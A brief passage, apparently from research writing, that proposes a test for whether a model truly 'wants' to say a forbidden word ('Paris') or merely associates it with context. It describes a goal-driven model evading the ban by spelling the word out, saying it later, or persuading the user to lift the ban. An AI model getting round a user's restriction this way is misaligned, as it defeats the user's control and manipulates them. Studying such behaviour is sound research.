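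A model that wanted to say the forbidden word "Paris" should look for other ways to say it, such as spelling it out letter by letter, using it in a later reply, or persuading the user to lift the ban. It should do this even in conversations where nothing makes the word likely. A model with just a strong association would tend to say "Paris" only where the text makes the word probable.
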